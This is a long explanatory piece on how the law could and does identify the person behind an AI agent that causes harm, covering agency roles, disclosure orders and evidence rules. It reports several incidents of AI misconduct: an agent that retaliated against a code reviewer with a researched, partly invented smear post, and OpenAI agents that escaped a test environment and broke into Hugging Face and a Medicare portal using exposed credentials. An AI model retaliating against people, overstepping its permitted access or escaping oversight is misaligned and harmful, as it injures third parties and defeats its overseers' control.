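# Obligations to identify the human principal behind an AI agent's harmful action

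## What does it mean to name the person behind an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as posting messages, making purchases or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. The person or organisation on whose behalf it acts is its principal. When an agent causes harm, someone else has to be held responsible, because the law does not treat an AI system as a person who can own money or face a sanction. The injured party often sees only an account name or a network address, not a person or organisation that could pay compensation.

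A duty to name is a legal obligation to tell an authority or an injured party who directed the agent. It would usually fall on the business that runs agents for other people, since that business is most likely to know. Legislators could instead make the business pay for the harm without requiring it to name anyone, or let it choose between naming the person and paying.

AI agents seldom disclose whom they work for. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports a count by the security company Arkose Labs. Even in sessions Arkose judged harmless, 97.7% of agents gave no verified account of themselves or the party they were acting for. Arkose has a commercial interest in the problem, and a session without a disclosure may still be traceable by other means. But if the figure is roughly right, an agent's failure to identify its principal is normal and not a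 sign of bad intent.

### The hotel, the host and the other parties

Suppose a hosting company runs agents for 10,000 customers, one of which is a hotel. The hotel's agent makes hundreds of false bookings at a rival hotel. The rival loses £20,000 and the customer gains £3,000. The rival can see the bookings, the contact details on them and perhaps the network address they came from, which would identify only the hosting company. It cannot tell from this whether the customer ordered the false bookings or only told the agent to bring in more guests.

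The host, or deployer, is the business that offers or runs agents for its users or staff. The user is whoever gave the agent its task, here someone at the customer's hotel. The operator configures the agent and keeps it running. The operator is often also the user, although a small hotel might well pay a consultant to do this work. The model provider supplies the AI model the agent runs on. The platform is the online service where the agent acts, here the rival's booking page or a travel site that lists the rival's rooms.

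One company can fill several of these roles, which makes the principal quick to find. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after about 700 of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that the state knew whom to sue because OpenAI owned the agents and had made the models. The principal is harder to identify in the hotel's case because the deployer and the user don't know each other, and the deployer has 9,999 other customers.

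### Why one agent may have several principals

In the ordinary law of agency, one person authorises another to deal with third parties on their behalf, and it is fairly clear who is the principal and who is the agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, argues that AI agents do not fit this pattern because too many parties steer them. The company that trains the model shapes its general behaviour, the company that hosts it adds standing instructions, a developer adds further prompts and tools, and the user types a request.

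The paper sets out five ways of assigning the legal roles. The AI might be the user's agent, or a subagent working under a company that is the user's agent. The company alone might be the user's agent, with the AI as its equipment. The AI might act for the company, with the user as an outsider, as when a traveller asks an airline's own AI agent for a cheap seat. Or there may be no agency relationship, as when a coding tool updates someone's blog under that person's name. The paper rejects the first two, arguing that an AI system cannot owe legal duties.

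The hotel's agent looks most like the blog example. The customer acted through software and is the principal in the everyday sense. Naming only the customer is less satisfactory if the host sells a ready-made "fill your rooms" agent and wrote the instructions that led it to attack competitors. The customer still gets the extra guests, but the host chose the method, so a rule that lets the host discharge its duty by naming the customer would be rather lenient on the host.

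More than one party within the customer's business may also count as the person behind the agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that the employee who uses an agent, the managers who review its actions and the corporation that employs them could each bear some responsibility. A hotel company and its night manager may both have directed the agent, so a duty to name has to specify which of them the host must identify, and the host may know only the company that pays the bill.

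The companies that make agents are unsure how the law will resolve this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) quotes the registration statement for Anthropic's share offering, in which the company tells investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions would legally bind the user or the business deploying it. Anthropic also warns that it may face claims over its agents' autonomous actions even where a customer configured, deployed or supervised the agents.

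### From the action to an agent, and from the agent to a person

Tracing a harmful action to a person requires two links, one from the action to a particular agent and another from that agent to a legal person. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe these links in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a paper on a Chinese national identity system for agents that they helped to build. In their account, a court or other legal proceeding joins the two. In the hotel's case, somebody has to show that the false bookings came from one specific agent among the thousands on the host's machines, and then that this agent belongs to a particular, legally identifiable customer.

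The link from an action to an account and the link from that account to a person can each fail separately. A host might have checked every customer's passport and still be unable to tell whose agent made the bookings, because all the agents reach the internet through the same few addresses and nobody kept the logs. Or the host might trace the bookings to one account with certainty, but have only a disposable email address for its owner. The network address in the rival's records won't solve either problem because, as Chan and colleagues observe, such addresses can change and different users can share them.

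The evidence also tends to be split between different parties. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual situation when an agent's model runs on the provider's computers. The victim sees the harmful act but not the account behind it, while the model provider sees the account and its requests to the model but not what the agent then did. According to the paper, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack while OpenAI was separately investigating odd activity in one of its own tests, and the attack was attributed only when the two inquiries connected.

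Investigators can and do trace such cases through company records and legal process. Chocron and colleagues do not call these cases unsolvable, but they object that each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and that agents may cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them.

For the false bookings, the host is better placed than the model provider to identify the person behind the agent. The host runs the agent, so it may have a record linking the outgoing requests to the customer's account. The model provider may know only that the host, its own customer, sent many requests that day. In that case, requiring the model provider to name its customer would reveal only the host's name, which the rival probably already has.

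Tracing an action to an agent becomes harder when agents create other agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant asked to speed up an internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems, and together they use a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody acknowledges the one that approved the route. Arbel and colleagues call tying each AI action to some human principal "thin" identification, and compare it to know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking, which require a bank to verify a customer's identity before serving them.

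A related term is identity binding, which means verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare it to the number plate and register that connect a car to a driver. They stress that the identity need not be public, any more than a number plate displays a name. (There are several technical ways to make the link, with different weaknesses.)

### Identifying someone and holding them liable

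Naming the person behind an AI agent means saying who they are, which is separate from deciding whether they are liable. Arbel and colleagues write that the law may or may not hold a human liable for what an AI did, but where it should, someone has to identify that human first. Blycha and colleagues also list "for whom does the agent act?" and "who is liable for the loss?" as separate questions, and place the agent's authority and the enforceability of any claim between them. They are promoting their own registration system, but the distinction doesn't depend on it.

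The rival hotel may get a name and still recover little or nothing. The customer may have given a harmless instruction, or an outsider may have hijacked the agent. A verified legal person can also, as He and colleagues concede, be a straw principal rather than the party actually responsible. Even a customer who is clearly responsible may have no money, or may live where an English judgment is hard to enforce.

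Liability can also arise without identifying a user. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a passenger, without needing to find out who had configured the chatbot. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. He et al. argue that watching agents, rating their reputations and restricting what they can do are useful but give an injured party no remedy, since one can "watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant". That seems right, but the defendant need not be the user. If the law makes the deployer liable, identifying the deployer can be enough.

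Current English law still gives the rival a reason to want the name. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body whose legal statements courts have cited, published one on AI harms in July 2026. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself. Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, legally responsible for a wrong committed by another acting for it, and an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot commit such a wrong. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using AI.

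A deployer's liability depends a good deal on what the user did. Pinsent Masons quotes the Taskforce's view that it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The Taskforce thinks liability is unlikely where a bad actor misused the system. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* gives the exceptions, which are that the AI was obviously dangerous or that the deployer should have prevented the misuse.

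The hotel example fits this only in part. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* covers non-deliberate harm and leaves out the economic torts, which deal with wrongful interference in another's business. If the customer ordered the false bookings, it does not cover the rival's claim against the customer. Its reasoning about deployers still shows the difficulty. The host can reply that a customer misused its service, and if a court accepts that, the rival can sue only the customer, whose identity the host knows but the rival does not.

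### Five possible rules

A legislature that wanted to deal with the false bookings could choose among at least five rules.

1. The deployer pays and nobody is named. The host would owe the rival its £20,000, or whatever penalty the law sets, and could keep the customer's identity to itself. It might then try to recover the money from the customer under their contract.
2. Name or pay. Under a name-or-pay rule an intermediary is liable itself unless it identifies the person responsible. The host would have to give the customer's name by some deadline or bear the £20,000. If it had kept no usable records, it would have to pay.
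3. A free-standing duty to name, with its own penalty. The host would have to answer a proper request for the name, and would commit a separate breach if it refused. Paying the rival's £20,000 would not buy it the right to stay silent.
4. Disclosure only on a court order. The host would have to do nothing until the rival had gone to court and persuaded a judge, and would then have to hand over whatever it had. The rival carries the trouble and expense of asking.
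5. Identity checks before use. The host would have to verify all 10,000 customers before running an agent for any of them, including the 9,999 who never touched the rival's booking page.

A legislature can combine these, and some do little alone. Identity checks ensure that a name is on record but give no one a right to see it. A court order is of little use against a host that never asked its customers who they were. None of the five links the bookings to the particular agent unless the law also requires the host to keep records of what its agents do.

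### Who receives the name

Any rule that requires naming the person behind an agent must also specify who receives the name. If it goes on a public register, the customer's guests and competitors can read it, whether or not the customer did anything wrong. If it goes to the rival, as the victim, the rival can write a letter or start a claim, but it also learns something about a competitor that may prove innocent. If it goes to the travel site, as the platform, the site can bar the customer without telling the rival. The police or a regulator can investigate, and may or may not pass the name on.

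There are options between publishing the principal's name and disclosing nothing. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and reveal it when needed, or that an agent could disclose only that some real person is responsible for it. An escrowed identity stays hidden in normal use and is revealed only through a set legal procedure. For China, He and colleagues favour this approach, with only a legal authority able to obtain the name. This would better protect the customer's privacy from the rival hotel, but the rival would have nobody to sue until the authority decided to act.

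## What has happened when an agent caused harm and its operator was unknown?

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. The agent's operator was unknown. Shambaugh described the incident in four blog posts, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). They show in unusual detail how much an injured party can find out alone.

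### The MJ Rathbun case

People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers had been receiving a lot of poor code written by AI, so they required any new contribution to involve a human who could show that they understood it. The agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people set up an agent on their own computer and leave it to work. It proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's own account of the dispute, reports a 36% gain in speed.

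Shambaugh closed the request under the human-involvement policy. He explains in the second post that the task was also one he had written up for beginners learning to contribute. The maintainers later decided the change was too fragile to be worth making.

The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that named Shambaugh in its title. The agent had looked through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information. The post accused him of prejudice against AI and attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition. According to Shambaugh, it also presented invented details as fact. A second post the same day listed what the agent had learned, including "Research is weaponizable".

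The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. Then Ars Technica, a technology news site, ran a story about the dispute with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Ars retracted the story and its reporter apologised. In the third post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh compares this with the agent's attack. Readers knew Ars had misquoted him and could complain to it, and Ars had a reputation to protect, but nobody could put the same pressure on whoever ran MJ Rathbun.

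Shambaugh asked for help analysing the agent's activity, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract it from GitHub, the code-sharing site where the dispute took place. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. No human works like that, so the pattern is good evidence that software was running, but it didn't help find the operator. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, which might have hinted at the operator's time zone, but he thought the result mostly reflected when American users were writing to the agent.

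Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. The fourth post on The Shamblog reproduces much of the statement. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several providers, which meant that no one company could see everything the agent was doing, though it isn't clear whether this was intentional.

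The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. The operator had supervised the agent only lightly, and when it reported a comment, usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the backlash, the operator told it to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* points out that the operator's apology was conditional on the experiment having "personally harmed" Shambaugh. The operator did not explain why the agent had kept running for six days after the attack.

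Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. By the time he published his fourth post, the account had become inactive and he had found some clues to the operator's location and background. He kept the clues to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database lists the deployer as unknown and the model as unidentified.

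### Why a name would not settle what happened

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI or prompted a chatbot by hand.

Shambaugh's case that the agent acted autonomously rests on several small pieces of evidence. The agent produced long posts back to back, faster than a person could have researched them, with factual errors typical of AI. The operator's statement reads differently, with spelling mistakes and another style of apostrophe. The agent also later apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd behaviour for a troll. But the operator is anonymous, could have sent instructions at any point in the 59 hours, and may have invented the configuration file published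 with the statement. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story going viral. If that was the operator, they had a profit motive, but Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists were more likely to be responsible.

Much of this evidence shows only that software wrote the text. It counts heavily against the 5% explanation but barely against the 20% one, because the GitHub record would look the same if the operator had typed a single line telling the agent to retaliate. Apart from the apology, the evidence that nobody typed such a line comes largely from the operator and the agent, so the 75% estimate may be a little high.

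Even if the agent did act alone, someone or something had made it combative. OpenClaw agents have a "soul document", a plain-English file describing their personality. MJ Rathbun's told it that it was a "scientific programming God" and "Don't stand down". The operator may have written those lines. But OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to revise it, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more aggressive lines had appeared. (A later section takes up who is responsible when nobody gave the order.)

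If Shambaugh learned the operator's name, he would have someone to write to or sue, but he still wouldn't know whether that person had ordered the attack, because the name would presumably be the same whichever explanation is right. To find out, he would need the private messages between the operator and the agent, and the edit history of the soul document, which he had asked for before the operator came forward. He had the agent's public activity on GitHub, but the rest would have been on the operator's virtual machine. If the operator has deleted it, the best evidence may be gone. The model providers may have kept some of the agent's requests, but each would have only the requests sent to it.

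Shambaugh argues that exactly how autonomous an agent was matters little to ordinary people, since either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. Shambaugh is right about the danger, but I expect the degree of autonomy to matter a good deal to the remedy, because a court is likely to view someone who ordered a smear differently from someone who left software unattended.

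The case also shows that identification requires two separate links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to its operator. The first was never in much doubt, because the agent signed its work. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to run the agent to prove it by posting a secret key from one of its accounts, and said they could stay anonymous. The operator did show that they could post on the agent's blog, which is decent proof of control over the agent but doesn't reveal who the operator is.

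### When the unknown operator was an AI company

The next well-documented case had a much larger operator. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out from start to finish, reaching some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. It had reconstructed much of what the agents did, but it did not know who was operating them.

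On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes the two possibilities Hugging Face had considered earlier, both of which were wrong. Hugging Face had thought the attack might have come from a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or from a freely downloadable one without restrictions.

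OpenAI's technical report has a section on how the company detected and investigated its models' unexpected behaviour, so OpenAI and Hugging Face had each noticed their own half of the events, as Chocron and colleagues describe. The two announcements came five days apart, and OpenAI's public admission came little more than a week after Hugging Face's detection. The companies may well have spoken privately before that admission.

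Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement while the attacker was still unknown, and said it would contact any customers or partners whose data had been affected. OpenAI later identified other third parties whose exposed credentials its agents had used in the attack. Learning the source also changed how Hugging Face saw the attack. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. An injured party may want to know who was responsible even if it doesn't plan to sue, partly to learn whether someone meant it harm.

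OpenAI could have understood the danger sooner. It published its fuller findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and the technical report. Drawing on these, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had the best records, but it did not draw the right conclusion from them in the roughly seven weeks before Hugging Face noticed anything.

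### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

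Outside researchers seem to have done at least some of the investigating. WCBM's *Citizen Sleuths Expose the Rogue AI Big Tech Hid* (2026) is a radio station's reprint of a rather partisan article, but it quotes a Washington Post investigation at length. The article credits Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, with finding that OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian public health website, presumably the Medicare portal. The lab also found an undisclosed attempt to hack a Canadian government site.

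It is less clear who first told the Australian government, and when OpenAI knew. If OpenAI knew in June, it withheld this from the government for about three months. If it had the logs but hadn't examined them properly, it was withholding nothing, and a rule requiring it to report breaches on discovery would have had no effect until it discovered this one. The second version is plausible, because the Post found that the companies had initially failed to detect some of their own agents' misbehaviour.

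The public was relying on volunteers to find and report such agents. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software engineer in Los Angeles, found agents abusing link-shortening services run by universities. "I should never be the one reporting any of this to anybody," he told the Post. The Post also reported that discoveries like these led members of Congress to press AI companies, especially OpenAI, to disclose more quickly what they know about their agents.

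OpenAI has since kept a public page on such cases, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, with updates for July, August and September. OpenAI writes there that it first saw the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security issue, and only later as one example of models resorting to unacceptable means to complete hard tasks. That may be partly why other victims took longer to emerge. A company investigating a single break-in looks for what happened to one victim, and has to check everything its models did only once it suspects a general tendency in them.

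### When the model provider works out who the user was

Model providers can sometimes recognise a harmful user before any victim asks. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes two covert campaigns that OpenAI disrupted and attributed to Russia and Iran in October. The people behind them used ChatGPT and fake journalist personas to plant propaganda in news outlets. OpenAI rated the campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale, and they were the first it had reported as high-impact.

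These cases seem to have involved people using a chatbot as a tool, not agents running on their own. But a provider whose model powers an agent would also see an account and the requests made from it. An editor who had published one of the fake journalists would see only the article and a plausible email address.

This sort of attribution is of limited use to an injured party. It points to a country or an organisation, which is enough for an editor deciding whether to trust a contributor, but it seldom identifies a person to sue. It also depends on the provider choosing to investigate and publish its findings. It works best when most of the activity goes through one provider. An operator who rotates between several, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, gives each provider less activity to recognise them by.

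### Where identification failed

Somebody could probably have identified MJ Rathbun's operator from existing records. GitHub hosted both the agent's account and its blog. The commercial model providers were presumably billing someone, and if the virtual machine ran on a rented server, the company renting it out also had a customer. These companies had no particular reason to share their records with each other, and Shambaugh had no quick way to make them do so (the next section covers what a victim can compel).

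A more careful operator could have left far fewer traces. Shambaugh points out that OpenClaw agents run on a mixture of commercial and freely available models, using software already installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. If an operator runs a downloaded model on a home machine, no model provider or hosting company has billing or customer records to identify them. The platform may have only a disposable email address and a network address. Only the operator could then usefully be required to name the person behind the agent, and in this case the operator knew and said nothing for six days.

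The Hugging Face case went better because one large company held the evidence Hugging Face lacked, was investigating, and was willing to admit what it found. A small firm with poor logs, or one that expected a ruinous lawsuit, might have stayed silent, and Hugging Face could not have identified it from its own logs.

None of these incidents closely resembles the hotel example, in which a host runs the agent and knows which customer gave it the task. MJ Rathbun's operator set up the software personally, so there may have been no separate deployer. OpenAI was the deployer, operator and principal, with no user to name. The difference from the hotel example may partly reflect which incidents get publicity, since a rival hotel with £20,000 of false bookings is unlikely to make the news. A duty to name the principal would have done little in any of the three incidents if it applied only to hosts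 with customers. The Australian government also did not know about the breach, so it could not have asked who was behind it.

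## How can a victim find out today who was behind an agent?

The rival hotel can start by writing to the host to ask who made the false bookings. The host will probably refuse, because it owes its customers confidentiality and can't easily tell whether the complaint is true. In England, the applicant must satisfy the court that disclosure is due, as Pinsent Masons explains in a note on one such dispute, and the courts don't expect the host to decide for itself. If the host refuses, the rival has to persuade a judge or the police to demand the name.

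### Norwich Pharmacal orders

In England a victim would usually apply for a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires a third party who became mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing to give the victim information, typically the wrongdoer's identity. The order is named after a drug company that won a 1974 case to make customs officials disclose who was importing a product it had patented. The officials had done nothing wrong, but Lord Reid reasoned that someone who innocently facilitates a wrong still has a duty to help put it right. He added that the victim may have to cover the expense.

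The hotel's problem resembles the one in *The Rugby Football Union v Consolidated Information Services Limited* (UK Supreme Court, 2012). The Rugby Football Union sells tickets cheaply to people involved in the sport and forbids resale above face value. Consolidated Information Services, then called Viagogo, ran a website where sellers could stay anonymous, and tickets with a face value of £20 to £55 were listed there for up to about £1,300. The union made test purchases, and its lawyers wrote to Viagogo to ask who the sellers were. Viagogo refused. The union then won a court order for the names, and two appeals against the order failed.

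A recent High Court order, *CTY v Google LLC* (High Court of Justice, 2026), sets out what an applicant has to establish:

1. There is a good arguable case that a person has committed a legal wrong against the applicant.
2. The third party was mixed up in the wrong and so facilitated it.
3. The third party can provide, or probably can, the information needed to pursue the wrongdoer.
4. Disclosure is an appropriate and proportionate response.

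The first condition may be hard to meet when an agent acted on its own, because the wrong has to be a person's. The rival would have to argue that the customer ordered the false bookings or was careless in letting the agent run. It needs only an arguable case at this stage, so it can probably still meet the condition, but a victim who doesn't know what the operator did may find it hard to identify a wrong.

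The second condition determines which companies have to answer. In *Tooley v Associated Newspapers*, a woman wanted The Guardian to name a source who had allegedly given it court documents. BCLP's *High Court's Refusal to Order Disclosure of Journalistic Source Underscores High Bar* (2026) explains that she failed because the newspaper had only received the information and published nothing, which made it a "mere witness". The judge contrasted the newspaper with a website operator that hosts anonymous posts and may well have facilitated the wrong. A host that runs the hotel's agent looks much more like the website operator. The model provider's position is less clear, but it supplied the text that directed the agent's next step, so it would struggle to argue that it was a mere witness.

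When weighing proportionality, judges consider several factors, including the strength of the claim, whether the applicant could get the information elsewhere and the privacy of the people named. The Supreme Court also lists whether the order might expose innocent people. This matters if the host's records are so poor that it can say only that the bookings came from an address twenty of its customers were sharing that night. An order for all twenty names would expose nineteen innocent hotels, and a judge might well refuse it.

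The applicant doesn't have to be planning a lawsuit. The Supreme Court confirmed that other forms of redress are enough, such as disciplining or dismissing an employee. The Supreme Court said in 2012 that the order need not be a remedy of last resort, and the judge in the Google case took the same view, although BCLP describes it as one.

### Foreign companies, deleted accounts and costs

Many of the companies that hold the relevant records are American. English courts used to hold that they could not let applicants serve these claims abroad (DLA Piper, 2022), but a rule change in October 2022 gave them that power. In the Google case, the judge used it to let a woman known as CTY serve her claim on Google in California by email.

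CTY wanted to know who had posted comments about her on YouTube under the name @LolaLieBuster. The commenter had revealed that the police were investigating her for stalking, and she strongly suspected a former partner. The judge thought she had a real prospect of getting the commenter's identity despite her suspicion, because other people might also have known about the investigation. He would not let her pursue the names of people who had only watched her videos, because watching a public video is not a wrong.

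The account holder had deleted the account between the end of January and mid-February 2026. CTY produced evidence that Google keeps the data for only about two months after a deletion request, so some of the records may have been days from deletion when the High Court heard her case on 31 March. The judge therefore ordered Google to preserve whatever remained until a full hearing in May. For an agent's victim, such a preservation order may matter more than the final order.

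A victim may also worry that the host will warn its customer, who could then delete the evidence. The High Court dealt with this risk in August 2026 in *MKR -v- Cloudflare and others (anonymity order)* (High Court of Justice, 2026). The claimant sought information from Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, and from three other internet companies. The judge barred all four from telling anyone associated with the websites involved about the claim. The case also shows that a victim can seek information from several companies at once, which would help where the platform, the host and the model provider each hold part of the evidence.

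The victim usually pays for all this. An innocent intermediary can ordinarily recover the cost of complying with an order, a rule the UK Supreme Court restated in *Cartier International AG and others v British Telecommunications Plc and another* (2018). Luxury brands had asked for orders making five internet providers block websites that sold counterfeits, and the court held that the brands should pay for the blocking. It rejected the argument that the providers should contribute because they profit from internet traffic. But it added that different considerations may apply to companies that host material, because they take a greater part in the infringement. A host that sold a "fill your rooms" agent and wrote its instructions could find it harder to claim its costs as an innocent party.

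The rival hotel also has to pay its own lawyers. The court set aside three hours for the hearing in the Google case, and preparing for a hearing like that can easily cost a good part of £20,000. The rival could try to recover the money from the customer later, but it has to spend it before knowing whether the customer can pay.

### Suing an unnamed defendant in the United States

In the United States, a victim can sue before knowing the defendant's name. The plaintiff files a claim against "John Doe" and asks the judge for permission to gather evidence early. Under federal rules, the parties normally can't gather evidence until they have met to plan the case, which is impossible if one of them is unknown. If the judge sees good cause, the plaintiff can send a subpoena, a legally binding demand for records, to whichever company might know who Doe is.

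A victim often needs more than one subpoena to identify an agent's operator. Had Shambaugh sued the operator of MJ Rathbun, he might have started by subpoenaing GitHub, which might have had little more than an email address and some IP addresses. He would then have needed a second subpoena to the internet or hosting company behind those addresses. Either company may notify its customer, who can ask the judge to cancel the subpoena without being publicly named. If the unnamed defendant was speaking anonymously, as MJ Rathbun's operator arguably was, many courts require stronger evidence from the plaintiff (a later section covers these tests).

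The deadline to sue may also pass before a victim learns who was responsible. Many states allow only a year to sue for defamation. A plaintiff who sues an unnamed "Doe" within that year but learns the name later may be too late, because several federal appeals courts have held that not knowing a defendant's identity isn't the kind of mistake that lets a plaintiff add the name after the deadline.

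A subpoena may also reveal who the operator was but not what they told the agent to do. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on electronic records, lets email companies and similar services give private litigants a customer's account details but not the contents of messages. How far the Act covers conversations with an AI model is unsettled. If it covers the operator's instructions to MJ Rathbun, Shambaugh could not have subpoenaed the model providers for them.

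Courts are less willing to order disclosure when the plaintiff is suing the AI company rather than the user. Eslinger (2025), in *Music Publishers Denied Anthropic User Info In AI Case*, reports that a federal judge in California refused to give music publishers the names of people who had used Claude to get song lyrics. The judge was not persuaded that the publishers needed the names for their case against Anthropic. Plaintiffs in the copyright litigation against OpenAI won access to 20 million ChatGPT logs, but the National Law Review notes that the logs were de-identified, which makes them no use for finding a person. A victim who is suing the user has a better argument for disclosure, because the case can't continue without the name.

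Some foreign victims can also use the American route. A federal statute allows a US court to order a company in its district to provide evidence for a case abroad, including one the applicant has not yet started. The rival hotel could use it against an American model provider, though it might learn only the host's name.

### When the police ask

If the harm may be a crime, the victim can report it and let investigators identify the person behind the agent. Investigators have stronger powers than the victim and don't charge the victim a fee. In the United States, they can use a subpoena to get a customer's name, address and payment details from a communications company. They generally need a warrant to read the contents of an account, and a judge must find probable cause before issuing one.

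Federal investigators in the US have begun using warrants to seek user data from AI companies. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant for a user's data from OpenAI. The suspected administrator of child-abuse websites had told an undercover officer that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts. Investigators then asked OpenAI who had typed them, much as the victim of an AI agent would want to know who was behind it. OpenAI handed over some data, but the investigators had apparently worked out who the suspect was from other things he told the officer.

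British police can also demand account data, and since October 2022 an agreement with the United States has let them send orders in serious cases directly to American companies. The rival hotel may struggle to get them to investigate, because although false bookings that cost £20,000 could be fraud, the police have larger frauds to pursue. If they do find the customer, they have no general duty to give the hotel the name so that it can sue.

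### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, criminal investigators in the European Union have had a faster way to get data from companies in other member states. Under the e-Evidence Regulation, a prosecutor in Lyon can send an order directly to a hosting company's office or legal representative in Dublin. Previously, the request would have gone through the Irish authorities. The company normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. Investigators can also order it to preserve data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. The rules also cover companies from outside the EU that offer services there, and a company that ignores an order can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

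The Regulation makes it easier to obtain data that identifies a user than other kinds of data. A prosecutor can order the disclosure of subscriber data, such as names, contact details and billing records, without a judge and for any criminal offence. The same rule applies to a separate category of data requested solely to identify a user, such as a network address and the time of the connection. To obtain the contents of an account, or records of someone's communications for other purposes, investigators need a judge and generally an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, although some computer crimes also qualify.

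The Regulation doesn't list AI services, so whether an AI company has to comply depends on what its service does. The Regulation covers communications providers, companies that deal in domain names and network addresses, and online services that let users communicate with each other. It also covers online services that store and process data for users, if storage is a defining part of the service.

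The host in the hotel example very probably qualifies, since it keeps its customers' agents, files and settings on its machines. There is also a fairly strong argument that a chatbot that saves every conversation is a storage service. The hardest case is a model provider that receives a request from an agent, returns an answer and keeps the exchange only briefly for security. Storage is hardly a defining part of that service, so the provider could reasonably dispute an order. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer for their own use isn't offering a service.

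Only the authorities can issue these orders. The Regulation allows a suspect or the suspect's lawyer to request one but gives victims no such right. What a victim learns depends on national procedure. In France, for instance, a victim who joins the criminal case as a civil party can usually see the file through a lawyer. The rival hotel is in England, so it would need a member state to open its own investigation.

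### If nobody kept a record

These routes can only reveal information that a company already has. A judge can order the host to preserve its logs but cannot recover logs the host has already deleted, and the e-Evidence Regulation imposes no general duty to retain data. If the host never recorded which customer's agent used which address at which time, the victim will still not learn who was behind the agent, even if the host answers every order truthfully.

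Delay makes this worse. If the agent in the Medicare case had belonged to a customer of a host that deleted its logs after two months, the best evidence would have been gone before the Australian government heard of the breach.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires some records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that companies use to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Such a system must be able to log events automatically, and its deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in professional work. In the hotel example the deployer is the customer, whom the rival would least want to rely on for evidence. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must also keep the logs it controls for the same period.

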